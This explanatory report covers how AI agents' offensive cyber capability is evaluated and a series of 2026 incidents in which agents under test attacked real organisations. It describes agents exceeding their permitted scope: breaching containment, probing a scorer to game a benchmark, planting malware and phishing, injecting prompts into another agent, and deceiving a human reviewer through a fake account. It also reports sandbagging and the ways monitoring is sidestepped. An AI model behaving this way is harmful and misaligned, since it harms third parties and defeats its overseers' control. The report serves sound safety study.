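The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, has tracked models on tasks of this kind since 2023. The models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports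 that a year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level.

By May 2026, even the longest of AISI's short-form tasks barely separated the best models. Six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

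Puzzles also leave out much of what makes an intrusion difficult. The player knows that a flaw exists and roughly where to look, and doesn't have to combine the result with anything else.

### Flaws in real software

Other benchmarks use real programs with known flaws. BountyBench, one of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's risk models, is an example. Real programs are larger and messier than puzzles, so success is better evidence of practical skill. But the agent still starts with the information that there is something to find, and the model's training data may have included descriptions of the flaw or its fix.

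Some tests of exploit writing have also reached their ceiling. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Goryachev, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark*). ExploitGym can still measure improvement, since Astra scored 42.4% there (Howroyd, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Security Implications*).

A harder test gives the agent current software in which nobody has planted a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one called FrontierCyber, which uses ordinary commercial software and hardware and sets a goal that testers can verify. Testers don't tell the agent how to reach the goal, and it may have to find a flaw the product's maker doesn't know about.

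Astra solved 63% of the easy FrontierCyber challenges and 30% of the medium ones, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 15%. Since GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the easy challenges, the difficulty labels are probably only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. Unlike ExploitBench, FrontierCyber still has plenty of unsolved challenges to distinguish stronger models.

### The Last Ones: a 32-step attack

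A cyber range tests whether an agent can link many such skills. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates the attack would take people about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, which has deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending it. In AISI's main comparison, each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

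| Model | Published | Average steps completed | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its development. Both Mythos results are for a model with the same name, but results from one checkpoint may not apply to a later one.

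Finishing even 30% of runs requires high reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the success rate per step would be the 32nd root of the completion rate:

- 0.30^(1/32) ≈ 0.963, or 96.3% per step
- 0.60^(1/32) ≈ 0.984, or 98.4% per step

Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% therefore doubles the number of completed attacks, though a test of single steps would barely detect the change.

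The steps were probably not equally hard. If they had been, and each run had stopped at its first failure, Mythos Preview, which finished 30% of its runs, would have completed about 18 steps on average. It averaged 22. Under the same assumptions, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, should have finished about 22% of its runs, but it finished none of its ten. Both results could be due to chance, but they would also fit an attack in which a few difficult steps near the end stopped most of the runs. In that case, a model that learned to get past those steps could go quite suddenly from never finishing to finishing most of the time.

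Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the completion rates. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten, and about 31% to 83% for six in ten. These intervals overlap, and two equally capable models that each succeed about half the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The runs on The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better.

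Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview never completed the attack because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

### How fast the feasible tasks are getting longer

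AISI also measures progress with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Length here means the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its short-form tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

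In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. At that faster rate, the tasks models can complete would become about 5.9 times as long in a year, compared with about 2.8 times at the earlier rate.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025. Doubling every 4.7 months would have raised that to about 40 minutes by April 2026, but by then models were solving tasks of eight hours or more. AISI can't tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite can't measure performance on longer tasks.

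Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend on one unusual model. The choice of tasks is a more serious worry, because only six are long, few experts have been timed on them, and a different six might have been much harder or easier for the models. METR's results for software tasks, a related but broader kind of work, are somewhat reassuring because they imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period.

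AISI warns against treating its curve as a forecast, and it has underestimated models at least once. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest range, Zero Energy, but two did.

### Getting the most out of a model

Elicitation is testers' term for getting a model to show the most it can do. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time, poor tools or a confusing task. In the second case, a more patient attacker could succeed with a model that had seemed safe in testing.

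Testers switch off safeguards as part of elicitation, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The results also give some warning of what people will be able to do with open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. AISI found that one open-weight model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short-form tasks and Opus 4.5 on its ranges, which put the model four to seven months behind the best models. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

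The number of tokens an agent can use also affects the results. GPT-5.5 didn't reliably solve the last of the six long tasks when AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens, but it succeeded on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. A tester who ran the task only with the limit would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the skill to solve it reliably.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance on AISI's first two ranges rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens would therefore add about as much progress as going from 1 million to 10 million. The researchers found no point at which progress stopped.

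Even 100 million tokens can be cheap for an attacker. The median costs AISI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy come to about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost less than $6 and 100 million cost about $230. The extortionist who demanded at least $75,000 from each victim would have been unlikely to give up after spending $6.

AISI keeps the small limit in its time-horizon tests because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit also makes models from different years easier to compare. The resulting time horizons are therefore more useful for measuring the rate of progress than for estimating what an attacker could do with a given model.

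The harness can also limit a model's performance. AISI used a simple one for its time-horizon tests and says that a better one would raise the scores. Internet access is harder to decide on, because real attackers have it but an agent under test can misuse it. AISI used to allow it in some tests to match an attacker's tools. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI tightened access after agents acted against real targets. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests offline, which is safer but may understate what the models could do.

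### Zero Energy: a range with no planted route

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

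The most important difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones is that Zero Energy had no planted route, so the agent had to find a way through that the designers hadn't intended. When designers plant weaknesses, they decide what the agent has to notice, and a model may recognise those weaknesses from similar exercises. Finding an unintended route comes close to part of OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber capability, which includes devising new attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

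The network had separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administration, and software that monitored individual machines for malicious activity. The agents started without login credentials and had to obtain a coded form of the main administrator's password for the research section.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
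|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its twelve successes are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 76%, but it is clearly far better on this range than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two Astra models differ on the range only in time and cost.

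According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents formed ideas about how a protected service worked, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, much as a researcher would. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. If it carries over to other networks, removing well-known weaknesses will protect a company less than it used to, because agents can look for new ones.

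The result is harder to interpret because AISI misconfigured a router in the range, which let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The runs therefore tested what an agent can do inside a network better than they tested whether it can get past a working outer barrier. Real networks also have configuration mistakes, and finding them is part of an intruder's job. AISI plans to fix the router and test both starting positions separately.

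AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models, so the results don't show whether they are ahead of other developers' models, such as Anthropic's, on this range. AISI expects to test other developers' models later.

### Defenders, alarms and untidy networks

AISI calls its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for this range, since a better harness or a larger budget could only improve the models' results. But the models might do worse against a real company, which may have defences that the range lacks.

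The biggest omission from these tests is human defenders. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to watch for intruders, isolate a machine or cancel a password. The Last Ones had even fewer defenses, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. An agent with no reason to avoid detection may choose fast, noisy methods that would get it caught on a monitored network.

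Speed would matter much more if there were defenders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing and stopping an attack. An attack that takes 42.6 hours would then have about a 1% chance of finishing. One that takes 15.4 hours would have about a 20% chance, and one that takes 5.3 hours about 57%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved every run they completed, but against this team the newer model would succeed far more often. The example assumes that a faster attack is no easier to notice in any given hour, which may well be false.

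Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says such attacks would be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time. He also says the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Some tests cover evasion. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra a set of short tasks on avoiding detection, network attacks and exploit development, and the model did better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a useful sign of progress, but getting past one security product in a short task is easier than staying unnoticed in a company for 15 hours.

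AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the security updates released from September 2026 onwards. Both probably made the attack easier. The simulated network was also small, with no real users or forgotten old systems. A larger network could slow an agent down by giving it more to search, but old systems and careless users would give it more ways in.

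Haigh noted that Zero Energy's simulated network may be more secure than many real companies' networks. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He bases this judgement on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, because nobody ran the test on a sample of real companies.

### Cloud accounts and limited credentials

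Zero Energy had no cloud services, although AISI says most organisations now rely on them. This matters because several of the most damaging intrusions in Anthropic's records began with a stolen credential for a cloud account or a developer's tools. Those attackers had to work out what else a valid credential would give them access to, whereas the agents in Zero Energy could reach the internal services but had no credential.

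A closer test would give the agent a credential with few permissions in a simulated cloud account and record how much further access it gained. The account would also need the leftovers found in a working company's systems, such as old keys in build systems and roles with excess, forgotten permissions. Goldberg and colleagues came close, but they asked the agents to find attack paths, not follow them, so their results measure how well an agent can map a cloud account.

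### What an agent adds to a person

None of these results directly measures uplift. AISI didn't test how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, and Hack The Box compared AI teams with human teams rather than comparing people with and without an agent.

A controlled trial comparing people who use an agent with people who work without one would need many participants. If 10% of novices succeeded without help and 30% with it, researchers would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. At 20 hours each, the trial would take 2,400 hours of participants' time. Testing experts would require a separate trial.

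If an agent can finish an attack alone, part of this trial is unnecessary for novices. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts with no human help. A novice who could start the same agent on the same range, with safeguards off, should do about as well without intervening. If almost no novices could finish the range by themselves, the uplift would be close to 60 percentage points, though with only ten runs it could be from about 30 to 80.

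The completion rate is much less informative about how much an agent would help experts, who might have finished the range anyway. A test in which the agent works alone can't measure how much time it would save them or how much further it would get with their help.

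## Attacks by agents under test that nobody ordered

In capability tests, testers order an agent to attack only a practice target that they control. In 2026, agents under test repeatedly went on to attack real companies and people. The techniques can be the same, but testers can authorise attacks only on their own simulated network, not on a company that has never heard of the test.

Refusal tests miss this kind of overreach because nobody makes a harmful request. An agent could refuse every malicious prompt and still attack an outsider when a permitted task proves difficult. Overreach also makes testing dangerous. Testers take a strong and sometimes unreleased model, switch off some of its safeguards, and give it a goal that requires breaking in. If the boundary around the test fails, outsiders are exposed to an agent that ordinary customers could not have used against them.

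Milder rule-breaking is common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found cheating attempts by every model it tested in its cyber evaluations, including in 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests. AISI counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action as cheating, so the figure does not measure how often models attack outsiders.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on several models that should have had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), containment failed and the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

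Fortune (2026) reported that month that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. METR later concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. On either account, a high score obtained this way would have been poor evidence of skill at writing exploits. The agent intruded into another company's systems, though Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that it "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously.

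OpenAI missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI blamed failures of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as much as security. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that the company learned its own agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July.

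Axios reports that safeguards on American models hindered Hugging Face's investigators when they tried to analyse the attack, so the investigators used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. This is a real example of wrongful refusals impeding a defender during a break-in.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a way to catch the attack and was not using it where its least tested models ran. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page outside analysis, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the earlier warning signs.

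### Real companies in place of practice targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, the earliest in April, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six took place in or through test environments run by Irregular. The agents had to complete capture-the-flag tasks against fictional targets. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. The instructions also set no limits on where the agents could look for the flag.

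In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked the real one, taking credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of a working database. Anthropic considers this the most serious impact it found.

In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the agent used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

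Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. At first it could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the attack.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is a poor estimate of how often an agent overreaches once it can reach a real target. The review covered runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Claude came across a suitable victim in far fewer of them.

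OpenAI (2026) reports a very similar case. One of its models, also in an Irregular test and also told it had no internet access, exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. It then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and has found no impact beyond the site's own data. It also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment.

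Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) links Meta's Muse Spark to a similar incident, which exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) lists Google and China's Moonshot AI among the other developers that have disclosed rogue or unwanted behaviour by agents. Because several developers are affected, a flaw in one company's training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

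### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

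In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These rates are hard to compare because the runs were not independent, and one agent's overreach may have made a later agent's more likely. One agent publicly posted its account details and instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. In GPT-5.6 Sol's one bad run, it reused a token that another developer's agent had left exposed.

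Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It had wrongly concluded, partly from a coincidental match in domain names, that infecting a real open-source project would give it control of a system in the range. It hid malware in a change it proposed to the project and sent phishing emails to two developers. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), it also planted a prompt injection to try to hijack one developer's Claude Code agent.

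A 24-year-old student, Sinan Can Demir, warned the project's maintainer that the change was malicious. The agent denied it and used a second fake account, posing as an independent reviewer, to argue against him. Demir later told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with AI agents, and that their replies had made him begin to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in a sandbox, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change.

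AISI found no real-world harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI published its account on 4 August, after telling GitHub, which helped remove what the agents had left behind.

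### The simulated supply-chain study

In September, AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers and tested for the same behaviour, this time with simulated targets instead of the real internet. It measured how often an agent would carry out a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task. Such an attack puts malicious code into software that other people install. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

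When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so clearer instructions do not fully prevent these attacks by this model.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks, but many people use agents so that they don't have to be there to answer.

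The 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often the released product attacks strangers, because ordinary users mostly ask for other work and OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. The model may also have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved better or worse because of them, which AISI calls the study's main limitation. The comparison between models reflects ability as well as tendency to attack, since a weaker model may attempt an attack and fail to complete it. However, AISI also found that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity than the other two models.

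OpenAI, by contrast, reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as circumventing controls, in realistic browsing and professional settings. Both findings can be true, since a model may behave better at office work and worse when it has an offensive goal and few safeguards. Security professionals are the people most likely to give it such a goal, and some have access to versions with looser restrictions, so AISI's result matters more for them than for ordinary programmers.

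AISI thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. As of August, it had seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. Help Net Security lists that case among incidents that occurred during tests.

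### Why the agents did it

Anthropic's main explanation is that its agents mistakenly believed their targets were part of the exercise. They had been told that they had no internet access, and test designers often include realistic details, so a real company could look simulated. This explanation can be checked against what each model did when evidence appeared that the target was real.

| Model and test | Evidence in the model's reasoning | What it did next |
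|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, four runs at Irregular | Recognised each time that the system was real | Continued in all four |
| Mythos 5 at Irregular | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then argued itself out of it | Continued |
| Anthropic's internal research model at Irregular | Concluded late in the run that the target was real | Stopped |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | Judged GitHub to be "genuinely real" | Continued |

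Mistaken belief explains how these attacks began much better than it explains why most of them continued. Anthropic says that models that kept going after recognising a real system did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. But Anthropic mentions such reasoning in describing only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs.

Mythos 5's reasoning is also suspiciously convenient. At Irregular, it took a system date in 2026 as proof that the environment was staged. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that at AISI, it judged that the year probably was 2026. It still seems to have concluded that the developers it was attacking were part of the evaluation.

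In October, AISI published an experiment that tested the explanation more directly. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of the attack so far and let it continue. In some versions, the summary stated that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. If a false belief had caused the attacks, this correction should have made them rarer, but The Indian Express reports that the rate did not fall. When asked, the model often agreed that attacking would be harmful and then attacked anyway. When it misjudged whether a target was real, it always mistook a real target for a simulated one.

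AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. If the model was used to artificial tests, it might simply have disbelieved the summary. That would explain the unchanged attack rate, but not why the model conceded that the attack would do harm.

Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original transcript. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13% of theirs. Because the replays started from that point in a run already known to have gone wrong, the 83% is not the chance that Mythos 5 would attack an outsider in a fresh test. The large gap between models suggests that the situation alone didn't make the attack inevitable.

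More of the evidence fits the explanation that the agents were pursuing the score, or more broadly the goal they were assigned. AISI says that its agents fundamentally acted to complete the task, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The difficulty of the tasks probably made overreach more likely. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the range without leaving the permitted scope. But agents also overreached in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the range as intended.

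Poor configuration explains how the agents at Irregular reached real victims, but it can't explain the Hugging Face incident, where the agents got past controls OpenAI had set up to stop them, or AISI's case, where the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for its internal research model, which stopped by itself (though later than Anthropic would have liked), but too generous for Opus 4.7.

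### What testers and developers changed

AISI first promised finer control over internet access, monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. By October it had decided to run future evaluations without internet access, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*. It has also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reports.

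Anthropic said it would monitor evaluation transcripts continuously and check its testing suppliers more rigorously. It also plans more training to discourage models from going to the lengths Mythos 5 did to publish its package. It thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. AISI's results with Astra are a reason not to rely on such a statement alone. Both Anthropic and AISI approached METR for independent reviews.

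OpenAI planned tighter network controls for its research systems, more monitoring of models' reasoning, changes to training and a central process for handling incidents. It intends to agree with outside testers in advance on the scope of a test, how to handle credentials and when the test must stop. It now treats unauthorised action by a model as a route to severe cyber harm separate from malicious users, and says it needs safeguards against both during development as well as before release. Irregular paused the affected evaluations and is writing a guide to containment.

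Configuration mistakes have continued, but the misconfigured router in Zero Energy put no real company at risk, because AISI ran those tests with the internet off, as Mathur notes.

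## The arguments for and against testing before release

Agents under test have broken into real companies, so it is fair to ask why anyone should test them for hacking. The argument for pre-deployment testing has five premises:

1. The harm an agent does depends on its capability and its willingness.
2. Nobody can work out either of these from how the developer built the model.
3. A release is hard to undo, and impossible to undo once the developer has published the weights.
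4. Without tests, evidence of danger arrives only after there are victims.
5. Developers make different decisions when they see the results.

### How well the premises hold up

The harm an attack does depends on the model's capability and willingness, but also on factors that a test of the model can't measure. In the Nx attack, ordinary malware did most of the harm, and in Unit 42's ransomware case, a rule protecting the company's shared code blocked the attacker's backdoors. Tests of willingness also need to cover overreach, which refusal tests miss.

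There is good evidence that developers can't work out a model's capabilities from how they built it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview result from its general strength in coding and reasoning. If so, a developer can't build a model that is strong at coding without also giving it hacking skills. OpenAI knew how it had trained GPT-6 Astra, but in August 2026 it still needed more tests to determine whether the model had reached the highest cyber level. Trends give a rough forecast of capability, though Mythos Preview beat the trend by a wide margin. A model's willingness to carry out malicious requests is even harder to forecast. Opus 5 refused fewer of these requests in Claude Code than Sonnet 5, a model from the same company.

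A closed release is easier to undo than an open-weight one. A developer that keeps the weights private can add classifiers, ban users or withdraw the model, although *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that releases the weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. Some effects of a closed release are permanent too, because withdrawing the model does not undo data theft, and an attack tool that an agent helped to build can run without it.

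Field evidence comes late. All the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied date from before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a developer that relied only on such records would be designing safeguards for the previous generation of models. The records still have one great advantage over tests, because they document real attackers.

### What happened when Astra reached the Critical level

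Whether results change decisions is easiest to judge from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a High level for cyber and a Critical level above it. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help;
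- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was inconclusive because its training data might have included those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while using fewer tokens, and it also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model.

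OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen protections. It trained the model to refuse more often, and Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop an agent during a task, and limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It began releasing the model two days after the announcement.

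The results changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. The framework lets OpenAI release a Critical model once it judges the safeguards sufficient, so a Critical rating triggers more precautions but does not bar release. The evidence that results change decisions is strongest for decisions that delay a release by a few weeks. There is much less evidence that results would lead a developer to abandon a product.

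### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

In April 2026, Anthropic went further and withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It committed up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

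Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments by June. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers under which security professionals have been able to apply to use its strongest models with fewer blocks since 6 October.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users |
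|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and payment networks | Organisations only, reviewed together with the US government | Up to 25 |

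Extortion and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier. In-house and government teams that want Red Team Access must confirm that somebody with authority over the target approves each test in advance. This requirement addresses attackers' use of false pretexts, although Anthropic still relies on the applicant's word about any particular test. The rules also guard against stolen access. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access accepts only keys that expire within seven days. After that date it accepts none, so members must use short-lived tokens. The two higher tiers already require members to switch such keys off.

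### Safety cases, and why the simplest kind stops working

Test results need an argument to connect them to a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are supposed to maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system.

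Goemans and colleagues drafted one for cyberattacks. It is an argument from inability, meaning that the model could not do unacceptable harm even with no safeguards at all. It runs in four steps:

1. The claim to be supported is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer lists the ways the model might cause harm, and concentrates on those that need the least ability. One example is a technically minded non-expert who, with the model's help, attacks critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice hacker.
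3. For each of these, the developer chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as capture-the-flag challenges, and sets a pass mark from how well real apprentices do.
4. Testers get the best performance they can out of the model and show that it stays below the mark.

If the model can't manage the easiest harmful attacks, it presumably can't manage harder ones either. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", ways the argument could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model is bad at. A government's hackers might have private training data that lets them get more out of the model than the testers did. The model might also deliberately underperform, though in 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of the time. OpenAI has since found that Astra can underperform undetected when told to.

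Developers cannot write tests for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline.

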